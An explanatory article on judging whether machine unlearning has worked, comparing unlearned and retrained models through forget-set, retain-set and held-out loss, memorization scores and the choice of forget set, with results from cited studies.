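# Has a model forgotten a datapoint? Judging unlearning by forget-set, retain-set and held-out loss

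## What it means for a model to have forgotten a datapoint

Machine unlearning removes the influence of chosen training examples from a trained model without training a new one from scratch. A model is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training adjusts the parameters so that the model's outputs fit a collection of examples, or datapoints, more closely. Each example shifts many parameters slightly, and no parameter is set by one example alone. Deleting a photograph from a company's disk therefore doesn't change a model that was already trained on it.

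"Forgetting" is a metaphor, so it needs a definition before anyone can test for it. The usual definition compares a model that has gone through unlearning with one that was never trained on the deleted examples. Much of the testing measures how well each model predicts the deleted examples, the rest of the training data, and examples that neither model was trained on.

### Why people ask for deletion

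In *Making AI Forget You*, Ginart, Guan and colleagues (2019) reproduce an email one of them received from the UK Biobank, which holds genetic and medical records of half a million participants. Some participants had withdrawn and wanted researchers to stop using their data. Researchers had already trained thousands of classifiers (models that sort inputs into categories) on these records, and for many standard kinds of model, the only way to remove one person's data completely was to retrain the model from scratch.

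In the European Union, such requests can have legal force. Article 17 of the General Data Protection Regulation (*Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2016) entitles people to have an organization erase their personal data "without undue delay" on any of several grounds, including withdrawn consent and unlawful processing. The article makes exceptions, such as for scientific research that erasure would seriously impair. It does not mention trained models, but the European Data Protection Board has taken the view that personal data can remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters (quoted in Grasshoff, Hansen and colleagues, *Models in the dark*, 2026).

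A model can also leak the data it was trained on. *Amnesiac Machine Learning* (Graves, Nagisetty and Ganesh, 2020) describes attacks in which an outsider uses a model's outputs to work out whether a particular record was in the training data. If the model predicts bankruptcy risk, just knowing that someone's record was in that data may reveal something about their finances.

Privacy is not the only reason to make a model forget data. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *The Term "Machine Unlearning" Is Overused in LLMs*, add copyright and licensing disputes over the text used to train large language models. Kurmanji, Triantafillou and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Unbounded Machine Unlearning*, list faulty data: outdated records, wrong labels and examples planted by an attacker.

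Discarding the model and training a new one on the remaining data always works. Grasshoff and colleagues report that many consider this the most compliant response to an erasure request, but that opinions differ on whether anyone can demand it. Juliussen and co-authors argue that Article 17 gives a legal basis for demanding full retraining. But the French data protection authority, CNIL, says an organization may in principle refuse because retraining "comes at a very high cost".

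Retraining a model can be slow. As early as 2019, Ginart and colleagues described training runs that took weeks, and the burden grows with the size of the model and the number of deletion requests, as Georgiev, Rinberg and colleagues (2024) note in *Attribute-to-Delete*. An unlearning method that saves little time over retraining is hardly worth having. A 2023 unlearning competition at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, allowed each entry roughly a fifth of the time that retraining would take, according to *Are we making progress in unlearning?* (Triantafillou, Kairouz and colleagues, 2024).

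### Loss and accuracy

Take a classifier that receives a photograph and assigns a probability to each possible label. Accuracy records only whether the label with the highest probability is the right one. The cross-entropy loss on the same datapoint is minus the natural logarithm of p, the probability that the model gives to the right label:

loss = −ln p

A model that gives the right answer a probability of 0.9 has a loss of 0.105, and one that gives it 0.1 has a loss of 2.303. The loss is zero when the probability is 1 and grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. A lower loss always means a better fit to the data. For a language model, the right answer is the next token (a word or a piece of one) in the text, and the loss on a passage is usually the average over its tokens.

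The two measures come apart quickly. For a classifier with only two labels they run as follows.

| Probability given to the right label | Loss | Accuracy counts it as |
|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | 0.001 | correct |
| 0.9 | 0.105 | correct |
| 0.51 | 0.673 | correct |
| 0.49 | 0.713 | wrong |
| 0.1 | 2.303 | wrong |
| 0.001 | 6.908 | wrong |

In the table, accuracy changes only between 0.51 and 0.49, where the loss hardly moves. The top two rows matter most for unlearning, because a good model will often label a photograph correctly whether or not the photograph was in its training data. Training on the photograph may still raise the model's confidence, say from 0.9 to 0.999. Accuracy then stays the same, while the loss falls by a factor of about a hundred.

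An average loss can hide large differences between datapoints. Ten datapoints with p = 0.5 each have an average loss of 0.69. Nine datapoints at 0.99 and one at 0.001 have almost the same average, 0.70, although the model is nearly certain about nine of them and badly wrong about the tenth. Neither average loss nor accuracy determines the other, so it matters which one a study measured and on which examples.

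### Three sets of data and three models

In the NeurIPS competition's scenario, a model predicts people's ages from photographs of their faces, and some of the people in the training photographs later ask for deletion. Their photographs are the *forget set*, the training examples whose influence has to be removed. A forget set may be a single datapoint. All the other training photographs are the *retain set*. The *held-out set* is a further set of photographs not used in training, which many papers call the test set or the validation set.

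The training data D consists of a forget set F and a retain set R. The *original model*, A(D), comes from running the training procedure A on all of D. The *retrained model*, A(R), comes from training on R alone, either from scratch or from the same starting checkpoint (a saved state of the parameters) as the original. The *unlearned model*, U(A(D), D, F), comes from applying the unlearning method U to the original model, given D and F.

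Each model has a *forget loss*, a *retain loss* and a *held-out loss*, which are its average losses on the three sets. We judge an unlearning method mainly by comparing the unlearned model's three losses with the retrained model's.

### Why the goal is not a model that is as wrong as possible

A model that has forgotten an example should usually still classify it correctly. Suppose the forget set is one photograph of a tabby cat and the retain set holds thousands of photographs of other cats. A model retrained on only the retain set may well give "cat" a probability of 0.9 for the tabby, because the other photographs are enough to teach it what cats look like. If the original model's loss on the tabby was 0.001, successful unlearning then raises it to only about 0.105. A model that gives "cat" a probability near zero is still affected by the photograph, since training on the retain set alone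 would not have produced that answer.

By the same standard, the forget loss should sometimes be high. If someone had mislabeled the tabby as "dog", the retrained model would give "dog" a low probability, so the forget loss, which uses the recorded label, should be high.

*Ascent Fails to Forget* (Mavrothalassitis, Puigdemont and colleagues, 2025) gives a bound for forget sets chosen at random from the training data. A model retrained without the forget set has never seen those examples, so its accuracy on them should be close to its accuracy on data in general. The probability that the two differ by more than a margin m is at most 2·exp(−2nm²), where n is the number of examples in the forget set. With a thousand examples and a margin of five percentage points, the bound is 1.3%. Test accuracy on modern image tasks is high, so a method that drives forget-set accuracy toward zero moves the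 model away from its target, the retrained model. For a single datapoint and the same margin, the bound is nearly 2, which is uninformative because a probability can't exceed 1. Average accuracy on unseen data is a poor guide to what the retrained model would do with one particular photograph.

*Validity-Gated Evaluation of Multimodal Machine Unlearning* (2026) reports a similar result for models that handle more than one kind of input. The retrained model still correctly answered 77–85% of the questions about the forget set, because some answers followed from the retained data. Pushing the unlearned model's accuracy below that range made it match the retrained model less closely.

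Kurmanji and colleagues point out that a noticeably poor result on an example can also harm privacy by revealing that someone had the example deleted. An outsider who sees an otherwise capable model confidently mislabel one clear photograph of a cat can guess that the photograph was deleted.

Not everyone who uses the word shares this goal. Kurmanji and colleagues define forgetting according to the application. For removing a bias, they want the highest possible error on the forget set, but for privacy they want an error only as high as retraining would give. Yoon and colleagues would reserve "machine unlearning" for the retraining standard and give the other aims other names, such as suppression, editing or alignment. They object that a model may score low on questions about the forgotten data merely because it has stopped answering them. They imagine a model that learned from unauthorized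 worked solutions to mathematics problems. Blocking its answers to those problems would look like success, but the model would keep the general skill it had gained from them. Under the retraining standard, it may keep that skill only if a model that never had the solutions would have it too.

Yoon and colleagues have the stronger argument when the question is whether particular datapoints still influence a model. "As wrong as possible" describes a behavior that someone wants from the model, and a model can be made to behave that way while the data still influences it.

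### A distribution of models, and how close is close enough

Retraining on the same data can produce different models, because training typically starts from random parameter values and takes the examples in random order. Both are fixed by the random seed, a number that the experimenter sets. Different seeds give slightly different parameters, and the variation can be large enough to affect the verdict on one datapoint. A(R) therefore stands for a probability distribution over models, and so does U(A(D), D, F). The goal is for the two distributions to match.

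Ginart and colleagues defined *exact unlearning* for one datapoint. For any dataset and any datapoint in it, the deletion procedure must produce models with the same distribution as training on the dataset without that datapoint. Retraining meets this definition trivially, so the difficulty is meeting it with less computation. For k-means clustering, which groups datapoints around a few centers, they found two procedures that made deletion on average more than 100 times more efficient than a standard algorithm across six datasets.

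Exact unlearning has been much harder for neural networks. The only exact methods that Triantafillou and colleagues reported in 2024 involve retraining at least part of the model. One method divides the training data among several sub-models and combines their answers, so deleting a datapoint requires retraining only the sub-model that was trained on it. If the forget set is spread across all the sub-models, they all need retraining, and the combined model may be less accurate than a single model even before any deletion.

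*Approximate unlearning* settles for a near match. The most common way to say how near comes from differential privacy, a theory that limits how much one person's record can change the output of a computation. An unlearning method satisfies the (ε, δ) definition if, for every set S of possible models,

Pr[U(A(D), D, F) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[A(R) ∈ S] + δ

and

Pr[A(R) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[U(A(D), D, F) ∈ S] + δ.

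For any property a model might have, the probability that an unlearned model has it is at most e^ε times the probability that a retrained model has it, plus a small allowance δ. The same bound holds with the two kinds of model swapped. When ε and δ are both zero, unlearned and retrained models have identical distributions, and the unlearning is exact.

Let the property be "has a loss below 0.05 on the tabby photograph", and suppose that 10% of retrained models have it. With ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.01, e^ε is about 1.65, so between 5.5% and 17.5% of unlearned models must have the property. One model's loss on the photograph would therefore be only weak evidence of whether the model was retrained or unlearned. Because the definition covers every property, it covers the loss on any example, whether or not the example is in the forget set.

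Both inequalities are necessary. Suppose retraining produces model A half the time and model B the other half, while unlearning always produces model A. The first inequality holds with ε = 0.7 and δ = 0. The second fails for every ε unless δ is at least 0.5, because retraining produces model B half the time and unlearning never does.

The details of the definition vary from paper to paper. Georgiev and colleagues require the inequalities to hold for every possible forget set, whereas Triantafillou and colleagues make the weaker demand that they hold for one fixed dataset and forget set. The reference also doesn't have to be ordinary retraining. Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo (2026), in *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms*, allow any reference procedure that uses only the retain set. Georgiev and colleagues call the choice of reference somewhat arbitrary, so long as the reference models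 are useful and do not depend on the forget set, though they too use retraining by default.

Some approximate methods are certified, meaning they come with a proof that they satisfy the definition for stated values of ε and δ. The rest are heuristic. Sarmasarkar and colleagues explain that most of the proofs need a convex loss, which is roughly one shaped like a single bowl. The loss of a deep neural network is not convex, and only a handful of recent methods are certified for such networks. Without a proof, researchers have to estimate ε from experiments.

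### The methods that recur in the experiments

Five heuristic methods come up again and again.

- Gradient ascent on the forget set runs ordinary training in reverse: for a datapoint with loss ℓ it changes the parameters θ to θ + β∇ℓ, a step of size β in the direction that raises the loss fastest, in the notation of Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2025), in *Provable Unlearning with Gradient Ascent on Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks*.
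- Fine-tuning on the retain set continues training without the forget set, in the hope that the influence of the missing examples will fade.
- The random-labels method, from Graves and colleagues, gives the forget set randomly chosen wrong labels and then trains briefly on the altered data.
- SCRUB, from Kurmanji and colleagues, starts with a copy of the original model and alternates between pushing the copy's output probabilities away from the original's on the forget set and keeping them close on the retain set, where it also trains on the ordinary loss.
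- Selective synaptic dampening, which Foster, Schoepf and Brintrup (2023) introduced in *Fast Machine Unlearning Without Retraining Through Selective Synaptic Dampening*, involves no further training: it picks out the parameters that matter disproportionately to the forget set, using a measure of sensitivity known as Fisher information, and shrinks them.

The word "amnesiac" has been used for two different unlearning methods. Foster and colleagues call the random-labels method "amnesiac", but Graves and colleagues had already used "amnesiac unlearning" for a procedure that stores the parameter changes from each batch of training examples and later subtracts the changes made by batches that contained the deleted data.

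None of the five reliably reproduces retraining. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, Sundaram and Chandrasekaran (2025), in *AMUN*, observe that approximate methods have generally failed to reach comparable accuracy and confidence on the forget set and on unseen data. Gradient ascent, for example, maximizes the forget loss, which according to *Negative Preference Optimization* (2024) should roughly "revert" the earlier training on that data. But the procedure doesn't indicate when the reversal is complete, which Georgiev and colleagues call the missing targets problem. Ascent should stop when the loss on a datapoint reaches the value it would have under the retrained model, but it can keep raising the loss without limit. Some datapoints may also reach that value sooner than others.

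The person running the method does not know this value, because finding it would require the retraining. For privacy uses of SCRUB, Kurmanji and colleagues substitute the final model's error on held-out examples of the same kind as the forget set. They save the model after every pass through the data, then go back to the saved version whose forget-set error is closest to that held-out error.

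## Forget-set loss and why a low value alone can mislead

"Low forget loss" has two opposite meanings in papers on unlearning. It can mean the model's ordinary prediction loss on the forget set is low, so the model still predicts that data well. But many unlearning methods minimize their own objective, and researchers often call the part that concerns the forget set the "forget loss". *Challenging Forgets* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2024) uses the negative of the ordinary loss as its forget loss. If a model gives the right label a probability of 0.1, the ordinary loss is 2.303 and this forget loss is −2.303. In methods that relabel the forget set, the forget loss is computed with a wrong label, so it is low when the model gives the wrong answer. With either objective, a low value means the method has done what its designers wanted.

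From here on, "forget loss" means the ordinary prediction loss. "Accuracy" can also be misread, because Fan and colleagues define "unlearning accuracy" as the share of the forget set that the model gets wrong.

### What a low or high forget loss can mean

A low forget loss has at least two possible explanations, and a high one has at least three.

| Forget loss after unlearning | Possible explanation | Forget loss of the retrained model |
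|---|---|---|
| Low | The model still memorizes the data (undershooting) | Clearly higher |
| Low | The model generalizes to the data from similar retained examples | Also low |
| High | The method has removed the data's influence | Also high |
| High | The method has pushed the loss past its target (overshooting) | Lower |
| High | The model now fails on retained data too (collapse) | Usually lower |

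The unlearned model's forget loss alone is not enough to tell these cases apart. The last column provides most of the information needed to distinguish them, but filling it in requires a retrained model or a good estimate of how one would behave.

### The memorization gap

The *memorization gap* is how much better the original model fits the forget set than the retrained model does:

memorization gap = forget loss of A(R) − forget loss of A(D)

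Both losses should be averages over several training seeds. The gap between them is how far unlearning has to move the forget loss. A method that raises the loss by 0.5 undershoots if the gap is 3 and overshoots by a lot if the gap is 0.01.

The gap is closely related to a score that Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, defined for a single datapoint with input x and label y in a dataset D:

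mem = Pr[A(D) predicts y for x] − Pr[A(D without the datapoint) predicts y for x]

The probabilities are over the randomness of training. If 98% of models trained with a photograph label it correctly and only 20% of models trained without it do, its score is 0.78. Feldman treats a label as memorized when the score exceeds some fixed constant, such as 0.5. A high score therefore requires that the model fits the example and that the rest of the data is not enough to predict its label.

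Feldman's score measures changes in the predicted label, not changes in the loss. If leaving a datapoint out of training lowers its probability from 0.999 to 0.9, its score is zero but its memorization gap is positive. The score is also defined for removing one datapoint at a time, whereas the gap applies to any forget set.

Feldman offers an explanation of why models memorize. Large datasets contain many rare kinds of example, such as birds photographed from unusual angles, and a training set may include only one example of a given kind. That example may represent a kind that will appear again, or it may be a one-off that won't. The training algorithm has no way to separate the two cases, so if it avoids memorizing one-offs, it also loses accuracy on the rare kinds that recur.

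Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, calculate that measuring the score directly, with a standard error below 0.1 for every example in a dataset of 50,000, would take millions of training runs. They instead trained 2,000 models on random 70% subsets of ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs. Each photograph was in the training data of some models but not others, so they could estimate every photograph's score from the same 2,000 models. About 32% of the photographs scored 0.3 or more. Photographs with high scores were a mixture of atypical, odd and mislabeled images, while those with low scores were much more typical.

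*Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) argues that Feldman's score measures generalization rather than memorization. Modern networks fit nearly all their training data, so the first probability is usually close to 1, and the score mostly reflects whether a model can classify the example without having trained on it. The paper instead measures how accurately a network predicts labels assigned to the examples at random, which it can't learn from other examples. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, this measure did not correlate with Feldman's score.

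For unlearning, the objection is partly a reason to use the score, because an evaluator needs to know what the model would do without the example. But it also means that a score near zero shows only that the example made little difference to the model's prediction of its label. The example could still have left a trace in the parameters.

Researchers have extended the idea to text under the name "counterfactual memorization", according to the survey *Memorization in deep learning* (2024).

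### Three examples

Suppose an original model gives the recorded label a probability of 0.999 on each of three photographs, so its loss on each is 0.001. Someone then asks to have one of them deleted. The probabilities for the retrained models below are invented, but they follow the pattern Feldman and Zhang found.

| Photograph to forget | Retrained model's probability for the recorded label | Retrained model's loss | Memorization gap | Feldman's score |
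|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near-duplicate of a retained photograph | 0.998 | 0.002 | 0.001 | about 0 |
| Typical cat | 0.95 | 0.051 | 0.050 | about 0 |
| Odd-looking cat, mislabeled "dog" | 0.02 | 3.912 | 3.911 | about 1 |

The original model's loss is the same in all three rows, so it gives no hint of how far unlearning should raise it.

For the near-duplicate, the right amount is almost nothing, because the model learns nearly everything from the retained copy that it learned from the deleted one. If the forget set includes both copies and no retained photograph resembles them, the retrained model may do badly on both, and the gap becomes large. Each copy has a score near zero when removed alone, but the pair can have a large gap, so adding up scores for single datapoints doesn't give the gap for a set.

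Near-duplicates also distort the estimates from 70% subsets. Suppose a model labels the photograph correctly whenever at least one of the two copies is in its training data, and never otherwise. Removing one copy from the full dataset changes nothing, so the true score is 0. But about 30% of the subsets without that copy also lack the other one, so the estimated score is about 0.3.

As with the tabby photograph earlier, the loss should rise a little for the typical cat and a lot for the mislabeled one. Feldman notes that memorizing a wrong label is unnecessary and can do harm when the dataset has many similar examples with correct labels, but algorithms tuned to fit rare examples tend to fit the wrong label too.

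### How the choice of forget set changes the result

Most early unlearning experiments used a random forget set. Fan and colleagues wanted to test unlearning on the set whose influence was hardest to erase, so they designed a search for it that alternates between two steps.

1. Given a provisional forget set, train a model to fit the other examples and to misfit the selected ones.
2. Shift the selection toward examples that this model still fits well.

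The search gives each training example a weight between 0 and 1, and after about 20 rounds the examples with the largest weights become the "worst-case" forget set. Fan and colleagues then retrained models without this set and measured the retrained models' error rate on it, although the search had used the loss.

When 10% of CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes) was chosen at random as the forget set, retrained ResNet-50 models, a standard type of image classifier, misclassified 5.56% of it, close to their 5.83% error on held-out photographs. On the worst-case forget set, they misclassified 0.00%. Perfect forgetting of that set therefore leaves no errors, and any error an unlearned model makes on it is a departure from retraining. The contrast was similar for a smaller classifier, ResNet-18, on harder datasets. Error was 25.06% on the random forget set and 0.13% on the worst-case set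 for CIFAR-100, and 36.40% and 0.78% for Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes.

Fan and colleagues also ran a membership inference test, which uses a model's outputs to predict whether an example was in its training data. For the ResNet-50 models, the test classified every example in the worst-case set as training data, although the retrained models had not been trained on any of them.

Most of the chosen examples were ordinary. In a dataset of celebrity portraits labeled by hair color, the worst-case set contained a large share of blonde women, a common and easily learned combination in that data. Training on CIFAR-100 without the worst-case 5% or 10% gave slightly better test accuracy than training on all of it.

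Fan and colleagues describe these examples as the hardest to unlearn, and suggest that the result is a reason to reconsider retraining as the definition of exact unlearning. That inference is weak, because retraining without the examples removes their influence by construction. The absence of errors shows only that the retained data was enough to predict their labels. The search finds data for which the forget-set error rate cannot be used to tell whether unlearning happened.

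Some of their own results also suggest this. One method they tested fine-tunes only the last layer of the network, so it changes very little. With ResNet-18 and a random forget set, its error rate on that set was 0.02%, well below the 5.28% from retraining. On the worst-case set, both error rates were 0.00%, so the method appeared to match retraining perfectly.

Zhao, Kurmanji and colleagues (2024), in *What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it*, call similar data easy to unlearn. They computed Feldman's score for the training examples in CIFAR-10 and built three forget sets of 3,000 examples each: those with the lowest scores, those nearest 0.5 and those with the highest. They judged each method by how closely its accuracy matched the retrained model's:

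match = (1 − |Δ forget|) × (1 − |Δ retain|) × (1 − |Δ held-out|)

Each Δ is the difference in accuracy between the unlearned and the retrained model on that set. A perfect match scores 1. They also scored the original model with no unlearning.

| Method | Low memorization | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 0.988 | 0.723 | 0.231 |
| Fine-tuning on the retain set | 0.933 | 0.884 | 0.760 |
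| Random labels | 0.709 | 0.548 | 0.877 |

The ranking of unlearning methods can reverse when only the forget set changes. On the least memorized examples, none of the seven methods in this comparison beat leaving the model alone. The random-labels method did worst there because it pushed forget-set accuracy below the retrained model's. On the most memorized examples, it was one of the two best, because retrained models also get many of those labels wrong.

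Zhao and colleagues took advantage of this. For a forget set with equal numbers of low, medium and high scorers, they left the low scorers alone, used fine-tuning for the medium ones, and used SalUn, a relabeling method that alters only selected parameters, for the high ones. The combination scored 0.965, while the best of four methods applied to the whole set scored 0.849. Because Feldman's score takes so much compute, they also tried a lighter substitute, the probability that the original model gave to the right label, averaged over its training. Its rank correlation with the score was −0.80 on CIFAR-10 and −0.91 on CIFAR-100, so it is useful for sorting examples but not for setting an exact target for one of them.

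Zhao and colleagues also found that unlearning depends on how thoroughly the forget set's examples are mixed with retained ones in the network's internal representation. Relabeling did especially badly when the two were closely mixed, and they suspect that forcing a wrong label on one example also changes the model's answers for its retained neighbors. On CIFAR-10, however, the more mixed sets also had higher average memorization scores (0.39 in the most mixed and 0.08 in the least), so this comparison doesn't fully separate the effect of mixing from that of memorization.

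A small random forget set will probably contain mostly examples the model has barely memorized, so a test on it can reveal almost nothing about unlearning. Wichert and Sikdar (2024), in *Rethinking Evaluation Methods for Machine Unlearning*, showed this for text. They trained DistilBERT, a small language model, to classify provisions in legal contracts, and chose 100 training examples at random to forget. The unlearning method, Knowledge Gap Alignment, is meant to make the model treat the forget set as it would treat unseen data. They measured performance by F1, which combines precision and recall, rather than loss.

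| Model | F1 on the forget set | F1 on held-out data |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 93.81% | 94.84% |
| Retrained | 93.27% | 94.79% |
| Unlearned | 94.69% | 94.88% |

The unlearned model's scores are close to the retrained model's, which is the usual standard for success, but the original model's scores are even closer. Wichert and Sikdar compared the parameters of the original and unlearned models layer by layer and found them almost identical.

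The method did worse when judged by the full output probabilities. On the forget set, the divergence between the retrained and unlearned models was 0.0235, against 0.0058 between the retrained and original models (zero would mean identical probabilities). By this measure, unlearning had moved the model away from the retrained model it was meant to match. Wichert and Sikdar conclude that the test can't distinguish failed unlearning from a forget set that had no influence to begin with. The problem is worse with this dataset because removing up to 90% of its training data did not significantly affect the retrained model's performance.

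With language models, someone may have to choose the forget set before unlearning. *What to Forget in Unlearning?* (2026) points out that a request often names a work or a behavior, while the unlearning algorithm needs particular passages of text. In its experiments, the same forget set affected a model's other abilities differently under three unlearning methods. A result for one choice of passages may therefore not carry over to another choice for the same request.

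### "The loss is still low, so the model remembers the datapoint"

Written out in full, this argument has two premises and a conclusion.

1. The unlearned model has a low loss on the datapoint.
2. A model can have a low loss on a datapoint only if that datapoint influenced it.
3. Therefore the datapoint still influences the unlearned model.

Premise 2 is false, because the retrained models in *Challenging Forgets* correctly labeled every example in the worst-case forget set without having trained on any of them.

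The argument works if the second premise is instead that a retrained model would have a higher loss on this datapoint, by more than the variation between training seeds. Retrained models have a loss of about 3.9 on the mislabeled cat, so an unlearned model with a loss of 0.001 has almost certainly kept the influence of the photograph. Retraining would give a loss of 0.05 on the typical cat, so that loss in an unlearned model would not show that the photograph's influence remains.

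A low loss on the typical cat is not evidence of forgetting either, because the original model, which has forgotten nothing, also has a low loss on it. When the memorization gap is small compared with the variation between seeds, the forget loss provides hardly any evidence for or against forgetting.

### "The loss is high, so the model has forgotten the datapoint"

This argument usually relies on a comparison with the original model.

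1. Before unlearning, the loss on the datapoint was low.
2. After unlearning, it is high.
3. The loss can rise that far only if the datapoint's influence is gone.
4. Therefore the model has forgotten the datapoint.

Here premise 3 is the false one, because a wrong answer can itself be an influence of the datapoint, as in the tabby example. In *Towards Natural Machine Unlearning*, He, Li and colleagues (2024) tracked forget-set accuracy as several relabeling methods unlearned a random 1% of the CIFAR-100 training data. Accuracy fell to the retrained model's level and then kept falling. Their explanation is that the new labels conflict with what the model learns from the retained data, so it has to remember the relabeled examples even more firmly to fit them.

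The damage doesn't always show up in accuracy. When Fan and colleagues applied the random-labels method to their worst-case set with ResNet-18, the unlearned models misclassified only 1.93% of it, close to the retrained models' 0.00%. Yet the membership inference test classed 96.70% of the set as never used in training, compared with 0.00% for the retrained models. Someone who took a high score on that test as proof of forgetting would have judged the unlearning a great success, even though the models' outputs were very different from those of a retrained model.

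Collapse also makes premise 3 false. A classifier that gives each of ten labels a probability of 0.1 has a loss of 2.303 on every datapoint, including the one to be forgotten. Fan and colleagues recorded a partial collapse with boundary shrinking, another relabeling method. The resulting model misclassified 29.75% of the worst-case forget set, but accuracy on the retain set fell from 100% to 78.34%.

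Even an average forget loss that equals the retrained model's can conceal overshooting on some datapoints and undershooting on others.

### Why data that was never learned can't test forgetting

For a high loss after unlearning to be evidence of forgetting, the loss must also have been low before. If the original model already did badly on the forget set, it will probably do badly afterward whatever the method does, so even a method that does nothing would pass.

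This affects Wichert and Sikdar's remedy for uninformative random forget sets, which is to select the training examples with the most influence on the model. They found these with influence functions, which estimate how the model would change if one example counted slightly more in training. On a dataset of movie-review sentences, the original model correctly classified 92.30% of a random 1% of the training data, but only 10.10% of the most influential 1%. A version with most of its layers frozen classified none of the influential examples correctly.

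The selection method probably contributes to this. The influence formula includes the gradient of the example's own loss, which tends to be large when the model fits the example badly. The influential sets showed differences between unlearned and retrained models that random sets did not, so they are useful for comparing the two. But low accuracy on them after unlearning is not evidence of forgetting, because accuracy was already low beforehand.

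An evaluator therefore has to show that the original model has something to forget before testing whether a method removed it. *Validity-Gated Evaluation of Multimodal Machine Unlearning* treats a test as valid only if the original model's accuracy on the forget set is at least 15 percentage points above the retrained model's.

A check based on accuracy can miss memorization when the forget set is a single datapoint. Suppose the original model gives the correct one of two labels a probability of 0.3, and the retrained model gives it 0.02. Both models predict the wrong label, so their accuracy is the same and Feldman's score would be about zero. But the loss is 1.204 for the original model and 3.912 for the retrained model, a memorization gap of 2.708. The original model did learn something from the datapoint, though not enough to predict its label correctly.

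## What retain-set loss and held-out loss add

A method can raise the forget loss by removing the influence of the forget set or by damaging the whole model. The retain loss and the held-out loss help distinguish the two. Suppose the forget loss of a ten-class classifier rises from 0.1 to 2.3. If the retain loss stays at 0.1, the change is specific to the forget set. If the retain loss also rises to 2.3, the model has collapsed and does no better than guessing evenly among the ten labels. The held-out loss can show damage that the retain loss misses, because a model can keep fitting memorized examples while getting worse at new ones.

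Retain-set results can show how much of a change on other data is general damage to the model. In *Confess What You Know*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained a language model on questions and answers from TOFU, a benchmark about 200 fictitious authors. They then used gradient ascent to make it forget five answers about each of 20 authors. The model's average probability for those answers fell from 0.995 to 0.312. For five other answers about each of the same authors, which were not in the forget set, it fell from 0.996 to 0.624. For the other 180 authors, it fell almost as far, from 0.995 to 0.658, so most of the drop on the related facts was general damage rather than forgetting that had spread from the forget set. Kim and colleagues separate the two effects by subtracting the rise in retain loss from the rise in loss on the facts of interest.

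### Why gradient ascent on the forget set changes the retain loss

The same parameters serve the forget set and the retain set, so a change made for one set usually affects the other. Let g_F be the gradient of the forget loss and g_R the gradient of the retain loss. Each is a list with one number per parameter, giving how fast that loss rises as the parameter increases. One step of gradient ascent of size β on the forget set gives new parameters

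θ′ = θ + β g_F

For a small step, the change in the retain loss is roughly the change in each parameter times the slope of the retain loss in that parameter, added up over all parameters:

L_R(θ′) − L_R(θ) ≈ (θ′ − θ) · g_R = β (g_F · g_R)

The retain loss therefore changes by the step size times the inner product of the two gradients. It rises if the inner product is positive, stays about the same if it is zero, and falls if it is negative. The same calculation for the forget loss gives β (g_F · g_F), which is never negative.

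In a model with two parameters, a forget gradient of (3, 4) and a step size of 0.01, one step of gradient ascent on the forget loss raises that loss by about 0.01 × 25 = 0.25. If the retain gradient is (2, 0), its inner product with the forget gradient is 6, so the retain loss rises by about 0.06. If the retain gradient is (4, −3), the inner product is zero, and the average retain loss stays roughly the same.

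The retain gradient is an average over all the retained examples, so the loss can rise on a few of them while it falls slightly on the rest. These few are likely to be the ones that resemble the forget set, because their gradients point in directions similar to those of the forget set. *Machine Unlearning under Retain-Forget Entanglement* (2026) likewise describes retained examples that correlate strongly with the forget set as particularly vulnerable. If the loss on 100 out of 35,000 retained images rises by 3, which is enough to make the model badly wrong about them, the average retain loss rises by less than 0.01.

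In *Similarity-Aware Machine Unlearning*, Citalamangalam Kumaran, Parakkal Unni and colleagues (2026) separately test the retained images that most resemble those in the forget set. For each forget-set image, they find the retained image of the same class with the most similar internal representation in the original model. On CIFAR-10, this picked out 4,575 of the 35,000 retained images. Accuracy on that subset can reveal damage that accuracy on the whole retain set would dilute.

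The formula describes a single small step and can mislead about a whole run. At an exact minimum of the loss over all the training data, the forget and retain gradients, weighted by the sizes of their sets, cancel. They therefore point in opposite directions, so the first tiny step of ascent on the forget loss lowers the retain loss. Damage comes later, when the parameters have moved away from the minimum and the gradients have changed. Kim and colleagues call the formula a single-step diagnostic and recompute it at every step.

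The size of the gradient also changes during the run. Di, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Label Smoothing Improves Machine Unlearning*, point out that the gradient on well-memorized data is close to zero, so gradient ascent has little effect at first. For cross-entropy loss, the slope with respect to the network's score for the right label has size 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives that label. The slope's size is 0.001 when p is 0.999, and 0.9 when p is 0.1. Ascent therefore tends to speed up as the forget loss rises, and a step size that seems harmless at the beginning can badly damage the model later. Di and colleagues also derive, under an approximation, the exact condition for ascent to arrive at the retrained model. When the condition fails, ascent can leave the parameters further from the retrained model's than they were before unlearning.

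### Asking a model to forget what it never learned

Someone who asks a company to delete their data usually can't see what the model was trained on, so the request may include facts that were never in the training data. Under the retraining standard, the company should do nothing about those facts, because leaving them out doesn't change the retrained model. If it tries to make the model forget them anyway, any effect on the retain set is damage with no benefit.

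Kim and colleagues tested such a request. They took the five trained answers about each of the 20 authors, added five that the model had not been trained on, and ran gradient ascent on all ten for the same 60 steps.

| Average probability of the right answer | Before unlearning | Request with trained facts only | Request with never-seen facts added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained facts in the request | 0.995 | 0.312 | 0.292 |
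| Facts about the 180 other authors | 0.995 | 0.658 | 0.412 |
| Facts about real authors | 0.058 | 0.063 | 0.004 |

The never-seen facts added almost nothing to the forgetting of the trained ones and mainly affected everything else. The gradients suggest why, since throughout the run the inner product with the retain gradient was much larger for the never-seen facts than for the trained ones. Kim and colleagues explain that the gradient on a memorized fact is fairly specific to that fact, whereas the model has no memory of a never-seen fact to target, so the gradient on it overlaps broadly with the retain gradient. A model also tends to give a low probability to an answer it has never learned, so by the 1 − p rule the gradient on that answer is large from the first step.

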